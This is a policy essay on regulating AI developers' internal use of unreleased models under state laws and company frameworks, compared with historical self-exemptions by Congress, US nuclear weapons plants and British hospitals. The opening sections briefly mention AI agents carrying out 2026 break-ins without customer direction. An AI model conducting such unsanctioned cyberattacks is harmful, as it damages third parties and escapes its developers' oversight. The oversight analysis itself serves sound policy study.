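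Regulators also cannot see which models companies have internally, which makes the other weaknesses harder to fix. They often have the power to demand documents, but without the complaints and independent studies that follow a release, they may not know which company to ask or what to ask for. New York's disclosure statements will identify the companies but not their models. The Commission's information requests are an example of the problem if the summer's incidents prompted them, because they came after the damage had become public.

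Regulators cannot easily check what they receive, because California and New York require summaries rather than the underlying test results or incident logs. An accurate summary can still leave a misleading impression, as Anthropic's public statement about its research speedup did.

Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper finished their analysis, and its audits could supply some of the verification they found missing, though an annual audit would still be slow for models that change weekly. How California applies SB 53 could also help. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, treats several basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed company frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. It also argues that California will need to respond to recursive self-improvement, which would happen largely through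 internal use.

### What the companies have promised

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company's promise about internal use is enforceable in California until the company changes it. The company can do so at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to have adequate safeguards in place before it deployed a model that reached High. It had to have safeguards during development only if a model reached Critical, a much higher level. For self-improvement, a model reached Critical when it could fully automate AI research.

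Google DeepMind addressed internal use more directly in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments, but only for models that had reached a critical level related to AI research. The term "large-scale" raises much the same problem as "extensively" in SB 53.

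Release is also the clearest trigger in Anthropic's safety policy, which can then require the company to publish a discussion of the risks. But Anthropic has also reported on models in internal use, and it carried out a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before using it more widely inside the company. That review checked the model's behaviour but did not require Anthropic to run it with the filters that protect public products.

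Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 allowed the clearest difference between internal use and public release. Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk, but a core research team could keep using it while the company worked to reduce the risk. At "critical" risk, Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. The main numerical limit in xAI's framework of August 2025 was for deployment. It said that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests in restricted areas, such as help with biological weapons.

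These choices make some sense. Members of the public cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, and a model that automates AI research does so mainly inside the company. Cyberattacks do not fit this division, because the agents behind the 2026 break-ins did not need a customer to direct them. OpenAI's 2025 framework required hacking safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the new reviews of internal use in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework did not cover hacking.

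### Duties for internal use and for release

| Law or policy | Internal use | Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Published framework covering internal risks; confidential summaries, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Public transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; same framework and incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, but with 72-hour incident reports and a disclosure statement before developing or operating a model in the state | Public transparency report; same framework, incident reports and disclosure statement |
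| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Regular summaries to the state; 72-hour incident reports; annual audits from 2028, whose reach into internal use is untested | Published framework; same incident reports and audits; transparency reports from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed; if covered, risk management and serious-incident reports, with exemptions for scientific research and for testing before use | Full duties for models, including a detailed report for signatories of the Code |
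| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Duty to take part in evaluations, but no ban on use for companies that refuse | No deployment without compliance |
| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Safeguards from the High level |
| Google DeepMind framework (September 2025) | Safety-case review of large-scale use, for AI-research capabilities only | Safety-case review at any relevant critical capability level |
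| Anthropic policy and practice (2026) | Risk reporting; 24-hour review before wider use of Mythos Preview | Discussion of risks for a significantly more capable model; filters on public products |
| Meta framework (February 2025) | Core research team only at high risk; development stops at critical risk | No release at high or critical risk |

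## What happened when Congress exempted itself from the laws it passed?

An institution has a self-exemption when it makes or enforces rules for others that it does not have to follow. The US Congress exempted itself from much of American employment law for more than a century.

James Madison had assured voters that Congress would not exempt itself from its own laws. In 1788 he wrote Federalist 57, one of a series of essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution, to answer critics who feared that the House of Representatives would serve a privileged few. He wrote that members could pass no law without feeling "its full operation on themselves and their friends" (Bill of Rights Institute, *Excerpts of Federalist No. 57*), and he counted this among the strongest bonds between rulers and the people. But no clause of the Constitution required Congress to apply its laws to its own members.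 Madison asked what would stop the House from favouring them, and answered that it would mainly be the vigilance of the public.

### A century of exemptions

*Congressional Accountability and Denial* (Brudney, 1999) traces the exemptions back to the Civil Service Act of 1883, which restricted the use of government jobs as political favours, but only in the executive branch. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which governs minimum wages and overtime, at first covered private employers. In 1966 Congress extended it to state and local governments and to federal executive agencies, but not to its own staff. Congress extended the employment provisions of the 1964 Civil Rights Act in much the same way in 1972, and the 1967 age discrimination law in 1974.

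These omissions are hard to explain as oversights, because each time Congress extended an existing law to public employers but left out its own offices. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the main workplace safety law, did not apply to Congress either. By 1979 Senator John Glenn was calling Congress "the last plantation".

### The separation-of-powers defence

Congress had a serious reason for caution, because agencies under the president enforce most employment law. The Department of Labor inspects workplaces, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates discrimination complaints. If the Department of Labor could inspect the offices of a Senate committee that was investigating it, demand the committee's personnel records and take its chairman to court over unpaid overtime, the department would have leverage over the committee. Even an honest inspection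 might look like retaliation, and a cautious senator might go easy on the department to avoid being inspected.

The Constitution guards against this kind of pressure. It lets each chamber discipline its own members and bars anyone from questioning them "in any other place" about their speeches and debates. An outside investigation of how a senator treats close aides could reach into legislative work, because those aides help write the speeches and negotiate the bills. The Office of Compliance's *102(b) Report* (2004) quotes Representative Steny Hoyer, who said in 1995 that the exemptions began because members feared that executive enforcement would leave Congress less than "a co-equal branch of government". A joint congressional committee had concluded in 1993 that such enforcement might be unconstitutional in some situations.

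This is a strong argument against letting the president's agencies police Congress, but it is a weak reason to leave congressional staff without legal rights, because Congress could have created its own enforcer or let employees go straight to court. Some members also objected to enforcement by the courts, and the Supreme Court had never settled whether the speech and debate clause protects members when they act as employers. Brudney thinks the question is close for top aides but concludes that the clause does not protect members in that role, because the Court's decisions since 1970 protect legislating itself but not the related hiring and firing. The Heritage Foundation's *New Leadership Proposals Still Leave Congress Above the Law* (1994) quotes Ruth Bader Ginsburg suggesting that Congress itself arguably violated the spirit of the separation of powers by excusing itself from laws that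 everyone else had to obey.

The Heritage Foundation's *Should Congress Be Above the Law?* reported in 1993 that some members also argued that compliance would take too much time and money. Brudney suspects that members sometimes used the constitutional argument to hide their wish to keep running their offices as they pleased.

Before 1995, Congress tried policing itself. A 1975 House rule banned discrimination, but neither it nor a 1976 Senate resolution had any means of enforcement. In 1988 the House set up an office to hear complaints, with appeals going to a panel of House members and employees. Brudney explains that arrangements like this were likely to fail because members have partisan reasons to treat colleagues harshly or gently, and they need one another's votes the next day. Staff see this, so they have little reason to complain.

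### How the exemption ended

Two scandals in the early 1990s badly damaged Congress's reputation and made it harder to defend special rules for members, although neither concerned employment law. In 1992 the House disclosed that hundreds of current and former members had overdrawn their accounts at the House bank, which had covered their cheques without penalty. Prosecutors were also investigating embezzlement at the House post office.

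Opponents of the exemption had two different aims. John Boehner, then a young Republican congressman, called for safety inspections of Capitol Hill. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Congressmen Call for End To Special Exemptions*, he wanted to expose the hypocrisy of the exemption and to show that the rules were "a regulatory nightmare". Others wanted congressional staff to have the same rights as everyone else. The two groups could support the same bill, although the first hoped that living under the laws would make Congress pass fewer of them.

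In August 1994, the Democratic-controlled House voted 427 to 4 to apply ten labour laws to more than 35,000 employees of Congress and its support agencies. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Bill Extending Labor Rights to Congressional Workers* reported resistance from some senior senators, and the Senate did not pass the bill that year. In November, Republicans won both chambers on a platform that included ending the exemption.

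The new House passed its version on 4 January 1995, its first day, by 429 to 0. The Senate followed a week later by 98 to 1, with only Robert Byrd of West Virginia opposed, and President Clinton signed the *Congressional Accountability Act of 1995* on 23 January. Its Senate sponsor, Chuck Grassley (2025), recalled in *Congressional Accountability Act Marks 30 Years on the Books* that the election was "the boost we needed", and that Senator Ted Stevens, who had opposed the bill, told him he hoped Grassley would be the first senator sued under it. The August vote suggests that the House was ready before the election. The election changed the Senate's willingness to act and how soon it did so.

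### How the 1995 Act works

The Act applied eleven laws to Congress. They cover wages and overtime, discrimination, disability, family leave, workplace safety, unions, lie-detector tests, mass layoffs and the jobs of returning veterans.

Congress met the separation-of-powers objection by keeping the president's agencies out and creating an Office of Compliance inside the legislative branch to handle complaints, inspect buildings and write regulations. The leaders of both parties in both chambers jointly appoint its five board members and can remove them only for causes such as incompetence or neglect of duty. The board excludes registered lobbyists, current and former members of Congress and, with a few exceptions, anyone who worked for the legislative branch in the previous four years.

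Under the Act, the office's draft regulations need Congress's approval. If Congress has not approved a regulation, hearing officers and courts generally apply the executive branch's equivalent, so Congress cannot escape a law by ignoring the draft.

The Act made an exception for employees in members' own offices and on committee staffs, who could unionise only once Congress had approved specific regulations. In 1996 the office concluded that unions for these employees raised no special constitutional problem or conflict of interest. House Republican leaders disagreed, and neither chamber scheduled a vote. Brudney found the matter still unresolved in 1999. The House approved regulations for its staff in 2022, but a new majority cancelled them in January 2023.

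The complaints procedure was slow and private. An employee first had to go through confidential counselling, normally for 30 days, and then confidential mediation for another 30. The employee then had to wait at least 30 more days before requesting a hearing or suing. Most settlements were paid from a Treasury account, so an office that mistreated someone usually did not have to pay out of its own budget.

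Some laws stayed outside the Act. The best known is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from executive agencies but not from Congress. The office had to report every two years on employment and public-access laws that still did not apply to Congress. For its first report, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997), the board reviewed the whole United States Code. It recommended closing several gaps, including one that left staff unprotected if they were fired for serving on a jury. Eight years later, in its 2004 report, the office was still asking for that protection. It also asked Congress to adopt the Whistleblower Protection Act and noted that nearly all its recommendations had been outstanding since at least 1998. A bill to adopt many of them had just died without a committee considering it.

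### Tunnels and settlements

The office's general counsel must inspect congressional workplaces at least once every two years. Inspectors found thousands of hazards in the 2005–06 round, but the most serious case was in the tunnels that carry steam and chilled water from the Capitol's power plant to the buildings around it. Crews worked there in extreme heat, among asbestos and crumbling concrete, with too few exits.

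The office had cited the Architect of the Capitol, the agency that maintains the complex, over tunnel hazards years before. In February 2006, with the tunnels still dangerous, the general counsel filed the office's first formal complaint. A settlement the following year gave the Architect five years to make the tunnels safe.

A private employer that ignores a safety citation can be fined for every day of delay, but the 1995 Act rules out fines. The Act gives the general counsel most of the Labor Department's inspection powers, but not the power to subpoena evidence during an investigation, and it leaves out the requirement that employers keep injury records. The office could find the danger and order the Architect to remove it, but had few ways to enforce the order.

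The complaints system came under scrutiny in late 2017, when women across the country were speaking publicly about sexual harassment at work. The office disclosed that it had paid more than $17 million in 264 awards and settlements since 1997. That total is a poor measure of harassment, because it includes disputes over pay, race, age and disability, and covers workplaces such as the Capitol Police. Still, the public learned that taxpayers had unknowingly funded settlements, including $84,000 in a sexual harassment case against a Texas congressman's office.

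In December 2018, Congress ended compulsory counselling and mediation and renamed the enforcer the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights. An employee now files a claim with the office and can then take it to federal court without waiting for a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Accountability Act's Employment Discrimination Provisions* (2026). Members must personally repay the Treasury for certain awards and settlements over harassment they committed, or over retaliation against someone who reported it. The office refers harassment claims against members and senior staff to the ethics committees and publishes discrimination payments every year.

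The statutory duty to repay does not cover discrimination without harassment, such as denying someone a promotion because of race. The House has partly closed this gap with a rule that blocks settlements over a member's own discrimination unless the member agrees to repay the money. A future House could drop the rule, and a pending bill would write the duty into law.

### The STOCK Act

Congress also faced criticism over its members' share trading. Members learn about regulations, contracts and investigations before investors do, and it was unclear whether insider-trading law barred them from trading on that knowledge. While a bill to settle the question was pending, the Associated Press listed other laws that still did not apply to Congress, including those on freedom of information and whistleblower protection.

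The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act, or STOCK Act, became law in April 2012. It confirmed that the ban on insider trading covers members of Congress and their staff. It also required them to report trades above $1,000 within 45 days and called for a searchable online database of financial disclosures, including those of senior staff and executive officials.

A year later Congress repealed part of this, with both chambers acting within two days and without a recorded vote. The repeal removed the requirement to post the disclosures of congressional staff and most executive officials online, after a study warned that publication could expose them to identity theft and security threats. The ban on insider trading and the requirement to report trades remained. Members' own disclosures stayed online but no longer had to be searchable, so a reporter comparing members' trades with their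 votes would have to go through the files one by one. The security concern was a reasonable argument for protecting junior officials, but a much weaker one for making elected politicians' records hard to search.

### The same standards, with weaker enforcement

Congress ended up with largely the same standards as other employers, but different enforcement. The Congressional Research Service notes that hearing officers and courts apply the precedents set under the original discrimination laws, so harassment is defined the same way in a senator's office as in a bank.

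| | Private employer | Congress under the 1995 Act | Congress since the 2018 reform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcer | Executive agencies and courts | Office of Compliance and courts | The same office, renamed, and courts |
| First step in most discrimination claims | Claim with the EEOC or a state equivalent | Compulsory counselling and mediation | Claim with the office |
| Fines for safety violations | Yes | No | No |
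| Punitive damages for discrimination | In some cases | No | No |
| Who pays discrimination settlements | The employer | The Treasury | The Treasury at first; members repay some harassment and retaliation claims |

Some of these differences have little to do with Congress favouring itself. Other government employees cannot win punitive damages either, and a fine on a public body mostly moves taxpayers' money from one account to another. But the separation of powers cannot explain all the differences. Congress could have given an enforcer inside the legislative branch subpoena power from the start, and it could have required members to repay harassment settlements in 1995, as it did in 2018.

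Critics at the Heritage Foundation warned in 1994 against an enforcement office under congressional control. The office proved more independent than their warning suggested. It sided with staff on unions, filed a complaint against the Architect of the Capitol and kept publishing lists of laws that Congress had not applied to itself. But Congress could mostly ignore it. In 2023 the office again submitted regulations on the rights of returning veterans, and by May 2026 Congress had not acted on them. A congressman's employee had brought a court case under the Act by 2002, according to the office's 2004 report, although Grassley said in 2025 that he didn't think anybody had been sued under it.

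## What happened when US nuclear weapons plants regulated themselves?

Congress's exemptions mostly hurt people who worked for Congress. The factories that built America's nuclear weapons also escaped rules that bound private companies, but their pollution spread beyond their sites. That makes them a closer parallel to AI developers, whose unreleased models have already damaged other companies. Between 1984 and 1992, courts and Congress gave outside regulators power over most of the plants' pollution. The Department of Energy, which owned the plants, kept control of most nuclear and worker safety.

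### One agency, two sets of rules

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb programme's laboratories and factories to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 act allowed private companies to run reactors, which the commission licensed and inspected. The commission's own weapons plants needed no licence. Contractors such as Dow Chemical ran many of them day to day, while the commission's staff set the safety rules and checked whether the contractors followed them.

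The commission also promoted the civilian industry it regulated. Because of this conflict of interest, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The weapons plants went to a separate agency, which both owned and regulated them and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Secrecy was the main justification for exempting the plants from outside regulation. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998), a report from Congress's audit agency, traces the exemptions to concerns about national security. A licence application might have revealed to the Soviet Union how much plutonium a plant handled and what it did with it. The plants were also supplying an arms race, and halting production could look more dangerous than a leak. In 1946 nearly everyone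 who understood plutonium worked for the government, so few outsiders could have inspected the plants.

The last argument was much weaker after 1974, because the NRC had its own nuclear specialists. Secrecy was a good reason to give inspectors security clearances and hold some hearings in private, but not to exclude outside inspectors. In 1995 an advisory committee the department had set up concluded that secrecy had served as a shield against public scrutiny.

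### Rocky Flats and Oak Ridge

Rocky Flats, a plant about 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. From the late 1950s its workers stored more than 5,000 drums of contaminated oil and solvent in an open field. Many corroded and leaked, and wind carried plutonium-contaminated soil off the site. In 1990 the Department of Energy estimated that about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the plant's ventilation ducts. The clean-up lasted until 2005 and cost about $7 billion. A study for the state of Colorado judged that the added cancer risk to most neighbours was small.

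The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used mercury to prepare lithium for hydrogen bombs. Early in 1983 a federal employee alleged that the site had pollution problems. That May the Department of Energy disclosed that the plant had lost, or could not account for, about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. The figures had been secret, partly because they gave clues to how much lithium the plant had produced. The secrecy protected real military information, but it also kept people downstream from learning about the mercury.

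### LEAF v. Hodel

The plants first lost their exemption from environmental law. Since 1976 the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act had required permits for handling hazardous waste. The Department of Energy argued that the act did not cover its weapons plants, because they came under the Atomic Energy Act, and that complying could force it to disclose classified information.

Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the department over Y-12. Around that time the Justice Department offered the department a more limited defence, advising that particular requirements might not apply if, for example, they conflicted with the ban on disclosing nuclear secrets or prevented the department from doing its authorised work. This defence would have protected the secrets without exempting the whole plant.

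In 1984 a federal court ruled in LEAF v. Hodel that the waste law did apply to Y-12. According to GAO, the department and its predecessors had paid little attention to the environmental consequences of their work until this lawsuit. The ruling opened the way for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states to regulate hazardous waste at the weapons plants. But compliance was slow, and the uranium-processing plant at Fernald still had no hazardous-waste permit when Ohio sued the department over the plant in 1986.

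### A safety board that can only advise

The waste law did not cover the risk of a nuclear accident. The ageing plants had gone nearly half a century without independent oversight, and by the late 1980s members of Congress could see that serious safety problems had built up, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) later recounted. Congress created the board in September 1988. That year, Congress also made the government's promise to cover contractors' liability for nuclear accidents conditional on compliance with the department's safety requirements (DNFSB, 2002).

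GAO's *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020) describes how the board works. Its five members and their technical staff review the designs of new plants, investigate accidents and unsafe practices, and send recommendations to the energy secretary. The secretary must accept or reject each recommendation in writing, publish the reasons and report them to Congress. The board can also require reports from the department. It cannot license a plant, write binding safety rules or fine anyone, and it does not oversee the Navy's reactor programme.

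The board is also small. In 2019 it had about 90 staff to oversee more than 150 facilities at ten sites, and it stationed inspectors at only five of those sites. Because it cannot give orders, it depends on finding problems early and on the department's reluctance to reject its advice in public.

### The raid on Rocky Flats

On 6 June 1989, more than 70 FBI and EPA agents with a search warrant raided Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant owned by the Department of Energy, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The department replaced the plant's contractor, Rockwell International, at the end of that year.

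In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, five of them felonies, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and they did not charge the department, which had owned the plant, set its production targets and supervised Rockwell.

Private groups were using the waste law too. In *Sierra Club v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (1991), Judge Babcock considered an environmental group's suit to stop alleged violations at Rocky Flats. In 1986, Ohio had also asked for fines over Fernald.

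### Could a state fine the department?

Ohio and the department settled nearly everything except the fines. The state wanted $250,000 for past violations of hazardous waste and water pollution laws. The department no longer argued that these laws did not apply to it, and instead claimed sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress has clearly allowed it.

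The Supreme Court decided the case on 21 April 1992, weeks after Rockwell's plea. The opinions, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), distinguish coercive fines, which enforce a court order, from punitive fines, which punish a past violation. A coercive fine might grow every day until a polluter obeys. The department accepted that it could face coercive fines, but the Court ruled that Congress had not clearly made it liable for punitive ones. Both laws listed the "persons" who could be fined, including states and cities, but left out the United States.

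Justice Souter, writing for the majority, doubted that agencies would ignore the law if they faced no punitive fines, because coercive fines could cost them just as much. Justice White, who dissented in part with two colleagues, wrote that federal facilities broke the water law twice as often as private industry did, and that the Departments of Defense and Energy had a 10 to 15 percent lower rate of compliance with the waste law. The Department of Energy expected to spend $40 billion to $70 billion over 20 years on cleaning up or containing its contamination.

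These figures do not prove that immunity caused the violations, since many federal plants were old and handled unusually dangerous materials. But White had the better practical argument, because an agency that pays no penalties for past violations can wait until somebody sues before it starts to comply.

Congress responded within six months with the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*, which exposed federal agencies to fines under the hazardous-waste law, "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive". The act also let authorised states inspect federal facilities and made agencies pay for the EPA's inspections. When President Bush signed it on 6 October, he recalled a promise to hold the government to the same environmental standards as private citizens.

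Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing Legislation Waiving Federal Immunity*, also settled that agencies would normally pay fines from their own budgets. A general government fund would otherwise have covered some of the fines, and Bush objected that this would remove their "coercive effect". Congress did not apply the same reasoning to itself three years later, when it let the Treasury pay most settlements with congressional staff.

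The act still gave the department some special treatment. It did not change the water-pollution law, so the part of the Supreme Court's ruling that dealt with that law stood. Agencies could not face criminal penalties, although their employees could. The department also got three years' protection from fines for storing mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and it could keep that protection afterwards if it followed an approved treatment plan. One reason was that nobody yet had a way to treat some of the waste. The department had to submit its treatment plans to state regulators or the EPA, which could reject them.

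### The plan to end self-regulation

The new laws left the department in charge of nuclear safety and most worker safety. In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that the department would seek regulation of worker safety by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most American workplaces. In 1995 the department's advisory committee called the contamination and the cost of cleaning it up "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed" and recommended outside regulation of nearly all safety at the department's sites.

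In 1996 the department endorsed a ten-year plan to hand oversight of nuclear safety to the NRC and of worker safety to OSHA. It said it would submit the necessary legislation but never did. O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, chose instead to test the idea at six to ten sites, with the NRC simulating regulation.

The department ran the tests at only three sites: a laboratory in Berkeley, a research facility at Oak Ridge and a fuel-storage basin in South Carolina. None had a nuclear reactor or made weapons. GAO complained that the department had left out the kinds of plant that had prompted calls for outside regulation. Berkeley's managers took part because they were confident of doing well. The NRC estimated that regulating their laboratory would take a fifth of one employee's time each year. In 1995 it had estimated that regulating the department's whole complex would require 1,100 to 1,600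 more staff and another $150 million to $200 million a year.

According to NRC (1999), the agency's existing rules could handle most of the issues at the three sites, and its inspectors had found no significant safety problems there. OSHA found 75 violations at Oak Ridge, classified 54 as serious and said two needed immediate correction.

In February 1999 a third energy secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the plan, saying the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits. Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, testified for GAO that the department's cost estimates looked inflated. The department had warned that dismantling two disused particle accelerators at Berkeley could add up to $75 million in costs. But the laboratory already planned to dismantle them, its latest estimate was about half that sum, and the NRC had said it would probably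 let the laboratory take its time.

The tests had revealed few nuclear hazards, which supported Richardson's view of the benefits. But the department had chosen relatively simple sites, where an outside regulator was unlikely to find many. The tests are therefore weak evidence of what the NRC would have found at a plant that handled plutonium for weapons, or of what regulating such a plant would have cost.

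In 2001 Congress tried a narrower plan, telling the department to prepare for outside regulation of its ten science laboratories, which did not include the main weapons sites. The department replied in July 2002 with a proposal for more studies. Jones (2002), in *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories*, reported that the department now called its position on outside regulation "neutral".

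The contractors who ran most of the laboratories wanted outside regulators if the department cut back its own supervision. They thought they could then reduce their safety and environmental staff by up to 30 percent. Jones also found that Britain and France used outside regulators for parts of their nuclear weapons research. British officials said the change had improved safety and made workers freer to raise concerns. They were unlikely to criticize a change they had made themselves, but the two countries' experience shows that a government can let outside regulators into secret nuclear work.

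### The 2018 dispute over access

Most of the weapons complex had no outside regulator, so the safety board remained its main independent check. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for how its staff and contractors dealt with the board.

The department had some reasonable complaints about the old rules. Its 2001 manual let the board accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the law did not give the board. The directors of the national laboratories complained in 2017 that the board had become a regulator in practice. But the order did much more than correct the manual. It let the department withhold documents it considered drafts or part of internal deliberations. It excluded facilities in the lower hazard categories. It also defined the public, whose safety the board was meant to protect, as people outside the site boundary,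 which left out the workers.

The law entitled the board to whatever access "the Board considers necessary". The order omitted those words, so the department would decide what the board needed to see. The board's staff found that the order could limit oversight to 29% of the department's defence nuclear facilities (DNFSB, 2018). Contractors would also need the department's permission to deal with the board's staff, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, a trade publication.

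The effects soon showed at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Since at least 1993, board staff had attended meetings there where specialists assessed the safety of work on the weapons. In May 2018, officials began excluding board staff from the deliberations. In April 2019, a board member said that staff at an unnamed site had been refused entry to meetings "two times in a row", as Leone reported in *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (2019).

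The energy secretary insisted that the order did not hinder the board's work, but GAO found that several of the order's provisions conflicted with the board's founding law or with long-standing practice. In December 2019 Congress amended that law to confirm the board's access and add the safety of employees and contractors to its mission. The department issued a revised order in June 2020.

GAO found that the department and the board could still disagree about when the secretary may refuse access, and recommended a written agreement, which both accepted. According to a later GAO report, the law now requires the department and its contractors to give the board "prompt and unfettered access". Congress did not give the board power to license plants or fine their operators, so the secretary can still reject its advice.

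## What ended self-policing in British hospitals and US government disease laboratories?

Until 1987, the inspectors who checked kitchens in Britain's state hospitals had no legal right to enter them, unlike the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons plants, which has a legal right to enter those plants. Ministers encouraged hospitals to let the inspectors in, but an inspector who found cockroaches could only write a report and could not force anyone to act on it.

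### Crown immunity

In British law, an act of Parliament does not normally bind the Crown, here meaning the state, unless it says so. Health authorities, the public bodies that ran National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, counted as servants of the Crown. According to Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, a patient who got food poisoning in hospital could sue the health authority for damages, but nobody could prosecute the authority for breaking hygiene rules.

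Food hygiene law did not apply to NHS kitchens, although governments told health authorities to behave as if it did. Workplace safety law applied, but without its usual penalties. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces it, explains in *Proceeding against Crown employees* that its inspectors cannot prosecute a Crown body or serve it with a binding order to fix a hazard.

Environmental health officers, who work for local councils, were responsible for inspecting kitchens. Their professional body visited 1,627 hospitals in 1976–77 and found that 60% had food areas below the legal standard. It judged that 8% would have faced prosecution if they had not been immune. In 1985 it reported that 60% of about 1,000 hospital kitchens broke the rules and that 97 were bad enough to prosecute. The officers were campaigning for the power to enforce the law, so they had a reason to judge hospitals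 harshly. But when MPs debated the figures in February 1986, the health minister called them worrying and did not dispute them (Hansard).

### The outbreak at Stanley Royd

Stanley Royd was a 900-bed psychiatric hospital in Wakefield, in the north of England, and many of its patients were old and frail. On 26 August 1984 patients began to fall ill with salmonella poisoning. The outbreak affected 355 patients and 106 staff and caused or contributed to 19 deaths. The public inquiry concluded that raw chickens had probably brought the bacteria into the kitchen, and that patients most likely caught salmonella from cold roast beef that staff had not refrigerated properly. Norman Fowler, the social services secretary, gave Parliament these findings in January 1986 (Hansard (1986)).

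The hospital had already had salmonella outbreaks in 1974 and 1979. Michael Meacher, speaking for the opposition, told Parliament that seven years before the deaths a district medical officer had called the kitchens "a culinary disaster area", and that managers had kept postponing plans to improve them. *Food poison deaths probe may reveal NHS flaws* (Deer, 1985) and a later article for the Sunday Times reported evidence of rats, cockroaches, open drains and mouldy food. Environmental health officers had been warning the hospital for years.

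The regional and district health authorities blamed each other for the delays, although the inquiry found that money for a new kitchen had been available. "Who was managing this hospital is a question which remains unanswered," the inquiry's lawyer said. When the outbreak began, managers turned away infectious disease specialists who offered to help. Deer wrote that valuable clues had gone by the time outside experts got in.

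Accounts differ on how much the building was to blame. *In the shadow of the asylum*, a history of the outbreak, describes how the Victorian hospital made cleaning and cold storage difficult. Fowler told Parliament that physical defects had not caused the outbreak, because staff knew the rules of good catering and ignored them. Whichever account is right, inspectors had already found many problems in the kitchen.

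### An inquiry that defended the immunity

John Hugill, a senior lawyer, chaired the inquiry, which heard seven weeks of evidence in 1985. Its report severely criticised the hospital's managers but did not recommend ending Crown immunity. Every environmental health officer who gave evidence on the point said they would not have prosecuted Stanley Royd even if the law had allowed it. The inquiry suggested the milder measure of letting officers serve a formal "Crown notice" on a health authority.

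The officers' answer is the best evidence that immunity did not cause these deaths, but people who have never had a power may misjudge how they would have used it. Frank Dobson, an opposition MP, pointed out that the report itself accepted that officers approached hospitals differently from other premises because of the immunity.

Immunity also protected a hospital that inspectors did want to prosecute. Officers surveyed the kitchen at Liberton Hospital in Edinburgh in February 1985 and sent the authorities a report. They returned in April and found that the hospital had ignored nearly all their main recommendations. That December, 160 patients and staff got food poisoning, and officers found on a third visit that the hospital still had not acted. Edinburgh's director of environmental health said that without the immunity he would have felt obliged to report the hospital to the prosecutor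 after the second visit.

In November 1985 the health minister said he had "no immediate plans" to remove the immunity from the health service, though he was considering removing it for food hygiene (Hansard (1985)). When Fowler presented the inquiry's report on 21 January 1986, he still promised only a review. Sixteen days later he announced that the immunity would end for hospital catering (Hansard, 6 February 1986).

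The inquiry can hardly have persuaded him, since he was overruling it on this point, but he was under pressure from elsewhere. A television documentary about filthy hospital kitchens had aired the night before he presented the report. Richard Shepherd, an MP from the governing party, also had a bill to end the immunity. The bill was due for debate on 7 February and had supporters on both sides of the House. Shepherd said he had met no organisation that opposed it.

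### From kitchens to whole hospitals

The government's own bill gave environmental health officers a right to enter hospital kitchens, demand improvements, prosecute and, in the worst cases, seek closure. Dobson expected few prosecutions, but he thought the threat would make managers listen to inspectors they had been free to ignore. It would also force health authorities to decide who was responsible for a kitchen, which nobody at Stanley Royd had done.

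Ministers wanted the change to cover only food. Opposition MPs tried to add workplace safety, but the government voted them down in the House of Commons. Dobson joked that a well-informed cockroach would move from the kitchen to the operating theatre. A trade union had sent ministers eight cases of unsafe conditions, and HSE said it would have prosecuted in four of them if it could. The House of Lords then defeated the government on the issue, and in November 1986 ministers agreed to include workplace safety.

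During that debate (Hansard, 5 November 1986), the Labour MP Jack Ashley said that enforcement notices were 20 times as common for other premises as for Crown premises. In February he had put the ratio at 13. The number of kitchens that inspectors wanted to prosecute makes it hard to believe that Crown premises received fewer notices because they were safer.

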